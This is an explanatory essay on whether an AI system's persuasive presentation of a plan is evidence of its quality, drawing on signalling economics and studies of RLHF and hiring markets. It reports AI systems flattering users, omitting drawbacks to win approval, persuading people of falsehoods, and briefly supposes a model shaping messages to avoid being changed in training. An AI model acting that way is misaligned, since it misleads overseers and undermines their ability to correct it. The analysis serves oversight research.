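# When an AI's Persuasive Presentation of an Option Is Evidence of Its Quality

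## How can a presentation made to win approval tell you anything?

When an AI system proposes a course of action, it usually also writes the explanation people use to judge the proposal. Those people often know less about the proposal than the system does, and they cannot check everything they read. Economists have studied similar situations between people since the 1970s, such as a seller describing goods to a buyer or an applicant describing herself to an employer. In each case, the better-informed side gains from a favourable judgement. The economists' theories give conditions under which a favourable description is evidence that the thing described is good. Researchers now apply these theories to AI systems because developers train the systems partly on human approval.

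Suppose a hospital's head of IT asks an AI system for a plan to move patient records to a new database. The system examines the old database, plans a switch over a single weekend, and writes four pages in favour of the plan, with a timetable, a cost estimate and a section on risks. The system's developer counts her approval as a success, and so trains the system to produce more proposals like this one if she accepts the plan and fewer if she rejects it.

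The AI system is the presenter. It knows more about the plan than the overseer does, and it earns reward when the plan is accepted. The overseer is the head of IT, who judges the plan and decides whether to accept it. The plan's quality is how well the move would turn out by the hospital's own standards, which mostly means whether all the records are there on Monday morning. Its attractiveness is how good it looks to her after she reads the four pages.

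### Where the incentive comes from

Developers train most chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rates the model's responses to prompts and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company attributed the problem to a combination of changes, but noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

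*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: the reward the developer cares about, such as whether an answer is correct; the rating a hurried human gives; and the automatic score that replaces the human rating during training, because asking a person every time would cost too much. Training raises the automatic score, but it raises correctness only to the extent that the score tracks correctness. In the paper's experiments with small models, human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

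None of this requires the model to have a hidden aim, such as concealing a problem. Suppose that before RLHF it writes two sorts of proposal for the hospital, equally often. One includes a frank paragraph about old-format records that may not convert. The other leaves the paragraph out, and busy readers like it slightly better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard mathematical form of this training. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is how strongly the training favours high-reward responses, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the version without the paragraph scores one point higher and β is 1, its share rises from 50% to 73%. At β = 3 it reaches 95%.

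The one-point gap comes from the raters. Developers show them pairs of responses and fit the reward so that differences in score predict which response they choose, so their taste for smooth proposals ends up in the score. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with e^(βr) among the responses the model already gives. Such training therefore has little to amplify where the original model almost never shows the trait. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra holds for any trait.

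Some researchers deliberately use approval as a reward. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method in which the system earns an immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much each step improves future prospects. It argues that a system trained this way gains nothing from opaque long-term strategies, since a step the overseer can't understand brings no extra approval. This is a real safety benefit, but it also means that the reward depends on whether steps *seem* useful to the overseer, exactly as in the hospital's situation.

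### Informative, uninformative, misleading

A presentation is informative if it is more likely under one level of quality than under another. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a good plan looks attractive divided by the chance that a bad plan does. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who sees an attractive plan multiplies her prior odds that it is good by this ratio.

Suppose the head of IT knows that 30% of such plans turn out well, and suppose good plans look attractive 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 plans, 27 good ones and 21 bad ones will look attractive, so an attractive plan has a 27 in 48, or 56%, chance of turning out well. Equivalently, good plans are three times as likely as bad ones to look attractive, so seeing an attractive plan raises the odds that it is good from 3:7 to 9:7.

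If a more fluent writer drafted every proposal, so that bad plans also looked attractive 90% of the time, 27 good plans and 63 bad ones would look attractive. Her estimate would stay at 30%, so she would learn nothing about a plan's quality from how attractive it looked.

An attractive presentation can even be evidence against a plan. If 80% of good plans and 95% of bad ones look attractive, an attractive presentation lowers the estimated chance that the plan is good to about 27%, and a clumsy one raises it. Bad plans could look attractive more often if honest accounts of good plans include their drawbacks while the write-ups of weak plans get the most work.

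| Good plans that look attractive | Bad plans that look attractive | Estimate after an attractive presentation | Estimate after an unattractive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 95% | 27% | 63% |

An uninformative presentation does no harm to a reader who knows it is uninformative, but it misleads an overseer who still applies a likelihood ratio that no longer holds. Suppose the head of IT learned her ratio of 3 from years of proposals by human contractors, and she accepts any plan she thinks more likely than not to work. When the AI system takes over the writing, the true ratio falls to 1. She still gives every attractive proposal a 56% chance of working, so she accepts 90 plans out of 100 instead of 48. She accepts the same number of good plans as before, while the number of bad ones rises from 21 to 63.

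*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) measures the value of the information in an AI's message. It takes the best payoff for someone who knows exactly how messages relate to outcomes and subtracts the best payoff a decision-maker could get without the message. If the hospital gains one point for each good plan it accepts and loses one for each bad plan, its best policy without presentations is to refuse everything, for a total of zero. At a ratio of 3, an overseer who interprets the presentations correctly gains 6 points per hundred plans. At a ratio of 1, the presentations are worth nothing, and an overseer who still trusts them loses 36 points per hundred.

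In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science and logic questions with a language model told to argue for an assigned answer, whether true or false. In the last of five conversations, the model persuaded students 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treated as a likelihood ratio, these rates mean that a student who thought an answer had a 30% chance of being true should lower that estimate to 28% after being persuaded of it. These results are probably near the worst to expect, since the model was allowed to invent things and the last question was one the student had felt unsure about.

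The results from the earlier conversations are more relevant to the hospital. When students saw the right answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong adviser's success rate in persuading them fell from 56% to 35% over four rounds. In the experiments without that feedback, advisers with a record of being wrong were as persuasive as those with a record of being right. The head of IT gets feedback only after the weekend, and never on the plans she rejects.

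### What bare claims can convey

Whether the ratio differs from 1 depends heavily on the kind of message the presenter can send. Cheap talk consists of claims that the presenter can make without effort or penalty and that the overseer cannot check, such as "this migration is low-risk". A costly signal is an action that indicates quality because it is worthwhile only for presenters of good options. In verifiable disclosure, the presenter can stay silent or vague but cannot state anything false. For example, it may choose whether to hand over authentic logs from a rehearsal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two extremes of a continuum. Ordinary chat with an AI is close to cheap talk. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes the risks of cheap talk to any unstructured exchange in which the user demands little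 sourcing or verification.

A claim can be informative even when the speaker faces no penalty for lying. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that must assign a new employee, Sally, to either a demanding job or an easy one. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people dread it, Sally has no reason to lie, and the company can learn her ability by asking her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance, she will say she is able whether or not she is, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

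Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases in between, where the two sides share some interests but not others. The presenter can then convey only coarse information, and less of it the further their interests diverge. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the presenter wants the overseer to believe that the plan is 0.12 better than it is. The overseer can't rely on exact claims, because if she believes the stated figure, the presenter adds 0.12, and if she subtracts 0.12 to correct for this, the presenter adds 0.24.

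Two vague words can still be informative, though. Suppose "weak" means a plan worth less than 0.26 and "strong" means any other plan. When she hears "weak", she assumes the middle of that range, 0.13, and when she hears "strong", she assumes 0.63. A presenter whose plan is worth 0.20 would like her to believe 0.32. That is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so the presenter does better by honestly saying "weak", because saying "strong" would exaggerate too much. With a bias of 0.01, seven such words can be informative. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, the presenter's choice of words can't tell her anything about the plan's worth.

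A presenter that earns reward for acceptance alone, whatever the plan's quality, is in Sally's position with the better-paid job. Any phrase that raised the chance of acceptance would serve a bad plan as well as a good one, so presenters would attach it to both, and an overseer who understood this would stop responding to it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general statement: if the sender always wants the same yes, every equilibrium is uninformative. (An equilibrium is a state in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone.)

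Wolitzky also describes a seller with two goods who gains equally from selling either one, and so can credibly say which is better. In the worked example, the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. An AI that gets the same reward for either of two migration plans could likewise rank them honestly. Wolitzky points out that this honesty is fragile, since even a slight preference between the goods might determine what the seller says.

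Competition between presenters can also make their presentations informative. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model two chatbots, one with the facts and one without, each of which gains only if a human judge picks it. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the informed chatbot reports truthfully, and she can use her own rough knowledge to catch the uninformed one whenever its answer contradicts what she knows. If both answers fit, she favours the more extreme one, which removes the advantage of giving a safe, moderate answer. The basic model assumes the judge is sure that exactly one chatbot knows the answer, which would not be true of two drafts from the same system.

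Present-day models do not behave as the equilibrium theory predicts, at least when the conflict of interest comes from a prompt. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play Sobel and Crawford's game. Most of them announced the true value plus their bias, so a reader who knows the bias can subtract it and recover nearly all the information. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), the models' messages averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. This is limited reassurance, for two reasons. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they already have part of the strategic skill. Also, nobody had trained these models on the game's payoffs, whereas approval-based training repeatedly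 adjusts a model to its payoff.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists cheap talk and verifiable disclosure among the tools for studying what AI models will choose to reveal. It also lists persuasion, in which the presenter commits beforehand to a rule for what it will disclose, and delegation, in which the overseer commits to a rule for acting on reports. The agenda's questions include which strategies would be best for the AI, how stable the resulting equilibria are, and whether overseers could get more information by, for instance, limiting the form a message may take. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, among others, to apply such tools to AI alignment (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

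The agenda also identifies a way that AI differs from the situations studied in most of the economics. An employer has to take Sally's preferences as they are, but a developer can respond to what the presenter did last time by changing its preferences. A model that can tell it is in training may therefore have a reason to shape its messages to avoid that change.

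## When does expensive advertising show that a product is good?

A seller can spend money where buyers will see it, even if they have no reason to believe the seller's claims. The AI system's four pages in favour of the hospital's migration plan cost almost nothing to produce, whereas a national advertising campaign costs millions. Since the 1970s, economists have asked whether spending on advertising can itself be evidence about the product.

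The question began with a puzzle that the economist Phillip Nelson raised in papers of 1970 and 1974. Many advertisements contain hardly any facts, so why would they make a sensible person more inclined to buy the product? For example, a month-long Diet Coke promotion that ended on the day of the 1996 Super Bowl cost $30 million and featured the whole cast of the television series *Friends*. *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements* (Hertzendorf, 1996) gives an estimated fee of $250,000 to $500,000 for each actor. Viewers learned nothing about the drink, and they knew that the actors were there for the money.

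Nelson's answer depends on when a buyer discovers a product's quality. She can judge a search good, such as a coat, before paying, but she learns the quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by trying it. *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases* (Linnemer, 2008) adds credence goods, such as some medical treatments and car repairs, whose quality she may never learn. A false claim about a coat gains the seller little, because the buyer will inspect the coat. A restaurant's claim that its food is delicious is cheap talk. Nelson argued that for experience goods the buyer should attend to the size of the campaign instead. She might reason that only a firm that expects repeat customers could afford to spend so much on attracting them once. Economists call such spending money-burning, or dissipative advertising, because in theory the firm could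 do as well by burning banknotes in front of the same audience.

### The arithmetic of repeat sales

Suppose two restaurants open in the same street, one good and one bad, and nobody has eaten at either. First visits would earn either restaurant $10,000. Only the good restaurant's customers would return, earning it another $30,000. People in the neighbourhood try a new restaurant only if it has spent at least a certain amount on advertising.

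| Spending needed to attract customers | Good restaurant's profit | Bad restaurant's profit | Either restaurant's profit if nobody ever returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 25 | −5 | −5 |
| 45 | −5 | −35 | −35 |

Both restaurants would pay the same price for the campaign, but the good one would earn more from it. If it costs 5, both advertise, so the campaign doesn't show customers which restaurant has better food. If it costs 45, neither advertises. At any price between 10 and 40, the good restaurant would profit from advertising and the bad one would lose money. Customers who rely on the advertising are then right every time, so they have no reason to stop.

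Without repeat business, the good and bad restaurants each earn 10 from the campaign. Any amount worth spending for one is also worth spending for the other, so no level of spending shows which one is good.

The same thing happens if a website publishes reliable reviews within a week of the restaurant's opening. The good restaurant will then get its later 30 whether or not it advertises, so the campaign adds only the 10 from first visits. Linnemer points out that when a product's reputation spreads quickly by word of mouth or consumer reports, its later sales no longer depend on how many people bought it at the start. Nelson's argument therefore holds only if customers learn the quality by trying the product and would not have learned it otherwise.

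The arithmetic doesn't settle how much the good restaurant must spend. If customers would believe it was good only after it spent 35, it would spend 35 and keep 5. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986), narrowed the answer by asking what a bad seller would never do. A bad restaurant would lose money by spending 11 even if this convinced the whole neighbourhood that it was good. Customers who think this through should accept 11 as proof, so the good restaurant needs to spend only slightly more than 10.

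### When a bad seller gains more from advertising

The example assumes that first visits are equally profitable for both restaurants, but bad products often cost less to make. Suppose cheap ingredients raise the bad restaurant's earnings from first visits to 50. A campaign costing 45 is now profitable for the bad restaurant and loses money for the good one. Richard Schmalensee raised this objection in 1978. If buyers follow the rule that heavily advertised products are good, sellers of cheap, poor products may gain the most from advertising, and the rule leads buyers to them. This result requires buyers to keep following the rule despite their disappointments, which is why Linnemer describes it as an argument about limited rationality. If buyers kept track of their disappointments, they would stop responding to the advertising and it would no longer be profitable.

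*Advertising as a Signal* (Kihlstrom and Riordan, 1984) examines how much such cost differences matter when buyers do draw correct conclusions, in a market where firms take prices as given. In one version of the model, every good firm eventually gets a good reputation, with or without advertising. Advertising only lets a firm charge the price of a good product earlier, before buyers know its quality. A bad firm with lower unit costs makes more on each of these early sales, so it would gain more from advertising. Advertising can therefore signal quality only if making a better product raises fixed costs, such as specialised equipment, and not the cost of each further unit. In the other version, a firm that doesn't advertise never gets a reputation. A good firm then gains more from advertising, because all its later business depends on it, and this can make up for a somewhat higher unit cost.

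Milgrom and Roberts let a single seller choose its introductory price as well as its advertising. A good seller looks for the cheapest combination that a bad seller would not copy, which may include no advertising. Suppose a good product costs 6 to make, a bad one costs 2, and both sell for 10. If a small price rise drives one customer away, the good seller loses 4 in profit and the bad seller loses 8. A high price can thus signal quality by itself, as Bagwell and Riordan argue in *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991). They expect the price to fall as more buyers learn the quality.

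Repeat purchases can make the price rise hurt the good seller more. If the lost customer would have come back twice to the good seller and never to the bad one, the good seller loses 12 in all and the bad seller still loses 8. Because this counteracts the effect of the good seller's higher production cost, a high price alone may not be enough to set the good seller apart, but a high price combined with advertising can be. If the good product is instead cheaper to make, a low price is enough without advertising.

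Heavy advertising can be a sign of low quality. Bagwell and Overgaard (2005), in *Look How Little I'm Advertising!*, leave out repeat purchases and assume advertising brings in customers directly, for instance by making more people aware of the product. A good seller with high unit costs earns less on each extra sale than a bad seller does, so it loses less by having few customers. It charges more and advertises less than it would if buyers already knew the quality. Under fairly mild conditions it also advertises less than a bad seller, so a buyer who understood this market would be wary of a big campaign. Bagwell and Ramey, in *Advertising as Information* (1993), find that when buyers differ in how much quality they want, low-quality firms may be the ones that burn money on advertising, if their fixed costs are high enough.

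Linnemer found a fragile exception to the rule that advertising without repeat purchases can't separate good sellers from bad. He assumes that unit costs vary among sellers of the same quality. A high price would deter bad sellers with lower costs than the good seller's, while a low price would deter those with higher costs. No single price deters both groups, so the good seller also spends money on advertising. In equilibrium, it earns exactly what a bad seller with the same unit cost earns. That bad seller would lose nothing by copying it, so advertising signals quality only because bad sellers who are indifferent choose not to copy.

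### Spending that buyers only partly see

In all of these models, buyers know how much the seller spent. In practice, a viewer sees a few commercials and has to guess at the rest, so a bad seller can imitate a good one while spending less. Suppose the good restaurant buys twelve advertisements at 1 each, more than the bad restaurant could recover from first visits, and a typical resident notices one or two of them. The bad restaurant buys four. If half the neighbourhood notices one of the four and assumes it is part of a larger campaign, the bad restaurant spends 4 and earns 5.

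Hertzendorf explains celebrity endorsements as a response to this problem. A viewer who sees one ordinary commercial can be sure only that the firm spent tens of thousands of dollars. If Elton John is in it, she can infer that the firm spent millions. For the 1995 Super Bowl, Wilson Sporting Goods spent $1 million making a 60-second commercial and $2 million showing it, with no plans to show it again.

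The remedy is incomplete. Hertzendorf proves that if good and bad sellers both advertise in equilibrium, they pay for the same endorsement, because a cheaper one would reveal the bad seller. But the bad seller can still save money by showing its commercial less often, and a viewer who has seen it once may be unable to tell how often it runs.

### Cheap content that invites buyers to check

A rival explanation is that an advertisement's content can be credible, even though a false version would cost no more, when buyers can inspect the product before they pay. *Pedro Gardete* (Krakovsky 2013), a profile of the Stanford marketing professor, gives the example of someone who advertises a two-bedroom house as having four. People who want four bedrooms come to see it and leave, while those who want two never come. The seller therefore has no reason to lie, just as Sally has none when the two jobs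 suit different people.

That mechanism works only if buyers want different things. *Informative Advertising with Discretionary Search* (Gardete and Guo, 2014) shows that a claim can be credible even if all buyers start out alike. In the paper's model, a product is worth more to a buyer it suits, and its quality is the chance that it suits a buyer. A buyer can investigate first, which takes time and effort, or buy without looking. Suppose the product is worth 100 to a buyer it suits and 20 to one it doesn't. A good product suits 70% of buyers, a poor one suits 20%, and the time and effort of investigating are equivalent to losing 15.

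A buyer who believes the product is poor will pay 36 for it unseen (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20). Investigating is not worth 15 to her, so a seller who admits that the product is poor earns 36 per buyer. If the same seller calls it good, about 82% of buyers investigate, according to the model's formulas. Most of them discover that it doesn't suit them and refuse the higher price, so the seller earns at most about 26 per buyer. The seller of a good product also loses some sales to investigation, but earns about 57 by calling it good and only 36 by calling it poor, so both sellers do best by telling the truth.

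The result depends on the cost of checking. With these numbers, if checking cost 17 or more, nobody would do it, and every seller would call its product good. Sellers may also exaggerate when quality varies by degrees. In another of Gardete's models, which Krakovsky describes, a seller whose product deserves 1 or 2 out of 10 advertises it as a 3 or 4. Many customers leave once they see the product, but enough settle for it to keep the seller in business. Sellers of middling and excellent products describe them accurately, but a buyer who reads "value for money" can't tell a 4 from a 1.

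Dina Mayzlin and Jiwoong Shin (2011) proposed another solution to Nelson's puzzle, based on the invitation to check. An advertisement has room for only a few facts. A seller whose product has just one strong point will use the space to mention it, but a seller whose product is good in many respects may leave the facts out and encourage buyers to look for themselves, confident that they will like what they find. On this account, an advertisement without facts can be a sign of a good product even if the advertisement was cheap.

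### Tests on real buyers

Economists first looked for signalling by comparing advertising budgets with measures of quality. Caves and Greene did this in *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (1996) for nearly 200 products that *Consumer Reports* had evaluated. Linnemer describes the support for signalling from older studies of this kind as mixed. Sahni and Nair point out in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (2016) that these studies are also a weak test, because a signal matters for the part of quality that buyers can't look up, and anyone can read published ratings.

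Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. Horstmann and MacDonald (2003) followed prices and advertising for compact disc players from 1983 to 1992. Linnemer counts their results as evidence that advertising signals quality. Bagwell and Overgaard note that advertising for a player rose after its launch, while its price fell from the start. Money-burning models do not readily explain this pattern, because a signal is needed most when a product is new.

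Sahni and Nair instead ran an experiment with Zomato, a restaurant search service. An advertisement makes people aware of a restaurant, gives it a prominent position, describes it, and shows that the restaurant paid. Nelson's theory concerns only the last of these. To isolate the effect of knowing that a restaurant paid, Sahni and Nair randomly divided 265,975 users of Zomato's mobile app in 13 Asian cities into three groups during August and September 2014. One group saw no advertisements. Another saw additional restaurant listings that looked like ordinary search results. The largest group saw those listings in the same positions, with a label marking them as advertisements. The experiment promoted only restaurants that had already chosen to advertise on Zomato's website.

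| What users saw | Visited the restaurant's page | Called the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Advertisement without a label | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| Advertisement with a label | 1.18% | 0.055% |

The extra listing by itself brought a third more people to the restaurant's page but did not detectably increase calls. Adding the label raised calls by 77% (p = 0.002) but hardly changed page visits. Most of the calls were probably about a purchase, as were 81% of the roughly one thousand calls from 2010 that Sahni and Nair listened to. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate is based on roughly 23 calls without the label and 160 with it. The standard errors are consistent with an increase of about 30% to well over 100%.

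Sahni and Nair tested two other explanations for the label's effect. One was that the label caught users' attention. If so, it should have raised page visits most, and a bold outline around the listing should have strengthened the effect, but neither happened. The other was that unlabelled advertisements annoyed users who mistook them for poor search results. In that case, the label should have helped badly reviewed restaurants most, but it helped well-reviewed ones more.

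Signalling theory also predicts a larger effect where buyers know less. Among people searching outside their usual city, the label raised page visits from 0.71% to 1.73%, compared with a change from 1.11% to 1.17% among other users. The people searching outside their usual city made only four calls in total, too few for a comparison. Across the whole sample, the label increased calls more for restaurants with fewer ratings.

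The users also seem to have been right to respond. In 2016, Sahni and Nair looked up 283 randomly chosen restaurants. Among those with equal ratings in 2014, the restaurants that had advertised by then scored 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. Advertising therefore gave information about quality that the 2014 ratings did not.

The experiment gives good evidence that people think better of a restaurant when they learn that it pays for advertising, but much weaker evidence that they do so for Nelson's reason. Users saw a label but not how much the restaurant had spent, and Sahni and Nair had no data on restaurants' costs or on customers' later visits. They accept that users may simply have noticed that advertised restaurants on Zomato tend to be good, without working out an equilibrium. That pattern could arise because bad restaurants would lose money by advertising, or because successful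 restaurants have more money to spend. A direct test would compare restaurants that depend on regular customers with those that serve passing tourists, since advertising should be a weaker signal for the tourist restaurants. Sahni and Nair tried this but could not identify enough tourist restaurants.

Paid listings do not always help buyers and sellers. In *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, Moshary analysed an experiment in which an online shopping platform hid all sponsored listings from 3% of its visitors. The listings took sales from ordinary search results and reduced the total number of purchases, though the platform still profited from the advertising fees. Hiding the listings removed both their prominence and any signal, so the experiment doesn't test Nelson's theory. But it suggests that on some sites any benefit from signalling is too small to make up for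 pushing better matches down the page.

### The conditions

Nelson's argument works under three conditions:

- **A cost that buyers see.** They need to observe enough of the spending to know that it would have been a loss for a bad seller.
- **A return that depends on quality.** The spending must bring a good seller more than it brings a bad one, even after allowing for the bad seller's lower production costs.
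- **Buyers who learn the quality later and can withhold future purchases.** They must find out by trying the product, and the seller must need their later business.

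## Does a polished AI presentation meet the conditions for a costly signal?

The head of IT can see that the four pages on her desk are well organised, well written and closely fitted to her database. If a contractor had sent them, she might reasonably have inferred that he had spent several days on them and expected the plan to succeed. The AI system produced them in a minute or two, for perhaps a few cents of computing. She can't observe even that small cost, because the text could look the same whether the system had examined the old-format records thoroughly or barely looked at them.

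The system doesn't bear the cost either, since the hospital or the developer pays for the computing. Unless the developer's training penalizes length or computing time, making a longer and smoother case doesn't reduce the system's reward.

Making polish take more effort would not be enough to fix this. A system that earns the same reward for any accepted plan is like the two restaurants without repeat business. However much effort polish takes, the system will polish both the good plan and the bad one, or neither.

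A signal can also work because it is harder for some senders to produce than for others. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that if able people find studying easier, a degree can be evidence of ability even if the student learns nothing useful. A contractor who doesn't understand the database may struggle to write a detailed timetable for moving it. But an AI system can write a fluent timetable with about the same effort whether or not the plan would work. A good plan may still be easier to argue for because the facts support it, but clear prose and tidy layout don't depend on those facts.

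### When a bad result costs the system something

The good restaurant could afford its campaign because satisfied customers came back. The equivalent for an AI system would be losing something when people accept its plan and the plan fails.

Training can impose such a loss if the developer waits for the outcome and, when it is bad, trains the AI to make similar proposals less often. Developers often don't wait. If the head of IT approves the plan on Thursday and discovers missing records on Monday, a developer who scored the plan on Thursday will have counted it as a success. The MONA training method deliberately leaves later outcomes out of the reward, which removes the penalty for a step that looked good but turned out badly.

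Monitoring during the weekend could catch the failure early and limit the damage. But it changes the system's next proposal only if somebody feeds the result back through training, new instructions or persistent memory.

The hospital could also stop using the system. That would hurt the developer, who may respond by training a better model, but the model that wrote the plan had no stake in whether the hospital kept using the system.

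| Use | When the overseer learns the quality | Whether a bad result can affect later presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Code that someone runs | Often within minutes | Yes, if the developer trains on the results, but only for faults that show up |
| Forecast of next month's sales | After a month | Yes, if someone scores the forecasts and uses the scores |
| The hospital's migration | After one weekend | Only if the hospital reports the failure and the developer acts on it |
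| Advice on a ten-year strategy | Years later, mixed with other causes | Hardly |
| Opinion on a question nobody can settle | Never | No |

An AI model can build a track record faster than most human advisers. A contractor may do only a few migrations a year, while the same model may plan thousands. Even if no hospital ever moves its records twice, a developer that collected the outcomes could soon learn how often the model's attractive plans fail. But that track record would cover only one version of the model, and developers replace versions often.

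Polish still takes the system almost no effort under repeat use, so it does not become a costly signal. But repeat use can make the system's claims more credible. If a failed migration hurts the system more than an acceptance benefits it, the system does better by admitting that a weak plan is weak. It is then in the same position as Sally when she would dread the demanding job, and the head of IT can learn something by asking it. This matters most when she must accept the plan before she can check it. If she can run the code first, she learns more from the test results than from the presentation.

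### Job applications after ChatGPT

Hiring provides the most detailed evidence of what happens when a kind of writing that used to be informative becomes easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications there from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it addressed the particular job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it.

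Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers spent an average of a minute and a half per application. Even so, the proposals were informative. Workers who took longer wrote more closely tailored proposals, and hired workers with better proposals more often finished the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

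In April 2023 the platform introduced a button that writes proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By spring 2024, a proposal one standard deviation better was worth only $14.85, and its score no longer predicted whether the job would end with a five-star rating. The time workers spent still predicted this nearly as well as before, so careful applicants still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them by reading their proposals.

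Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market with no written signal. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed changes of that size in an actual market.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the launch of the same button, using 5.8 million bids for web-programming and marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans had the button, so they could be compared with workers who didn't. Using it raised the textual match between a cover letter and the job post by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had matched poorly gained the most.

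After the launch, the correlation between a well-matched letter and an invitation to talk fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, since employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers who had recently hired in the same fields reacted more strongly than newcomers. The correlation between invitations and the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, whereas wages fall by 5% in the simulation. Five months may be too short for such effects to appear, and the letters still had some value.

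Neither of these studies could observe workers' ability directly. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, recruited 343 people whose work experience they knew. Each person wrote pitches for a job or a start-up, in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. The experimenters told 801 evaluators which pitches involved ChatGPT and asked them how likely each writer was to be an expert.

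With ChatGPT, screening errors rose modestly, by 4% to 9% depending on the measure. The simplest measure, average squared error, rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. ChatGPT didn't lead evaluators to overestimate the pitch writers as a group, since they put the average chance of expertise at 45% with or without it. But they became less certain about individual writers, and the amount they would pay for an independent check rose from $37.27 to $39.37. The pitches were a weak signal even without ChatGPT, when evaluators rated experts' pitches 0.18 points above non-experts' on a five-point scale. With ChatGPT, the gap was 0.13 points.

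Easy access to writing tools doesn't always make a pitch a worse signal of expertise. In the model that Cowgill and colleagues use, the effect depends on whether the tool improves experts' pitches more than non-experts'. It did so for writers from non-English-speaking countries, and evaluators judged those writers more accurately when the writers had ChatGPT. This may be because experts with limited English still know their field's terminology and can use it to guide the tool.

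*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a 2021 experiment with 480,948 people joining an online job market. Half were given software that corrected spelling and grammar and suggested clearer wording, and they were 8% more likely to find work. If good writing had been a signal of ability, employers should have been disappointed with the extra hires, but the average rating employers gave was 8.84 out of 10 in both groups. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers understand the facts in a résumé. The software worked on text that jobseekers had written themselves, whereas ChatGPT can also supply the substance. An AI's polish may similarly make a sound plan easier for the head of IT to follow, without being evidence that the plan is sound.

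A long, specific job post can be a signal too, because it suggests that the employer is serious about hiring. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, tested what happens when writing one no longer takes that effort. The sample, described in an earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (2024), was 181,962 new employers on an online job market in June and July 2023, some of whom were offered an AI-written first draft based on a sentence or two. Employers who got the offer spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to publish a post, but they made no more hires. Wiles and Horton estimate that the resulting losses, largely jobseekers' wasted time, were six times the value of the time employers saved. When a proposal takes no effort to write, an overseer may likewise receive proposals for options that nobody would have thought worth writing up.

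### Complex prose in scientific papers

In science, good writing has stopped being a signal of quality and may even have become a sign of poor quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and identified probable AI assistance from the vocabulary of the abstracts. Authors who began using AI then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the archive.

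Kusumegi and colleagues compared the writing complexity of papers posted since 2023, measured by sentence and word length, with whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published them by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

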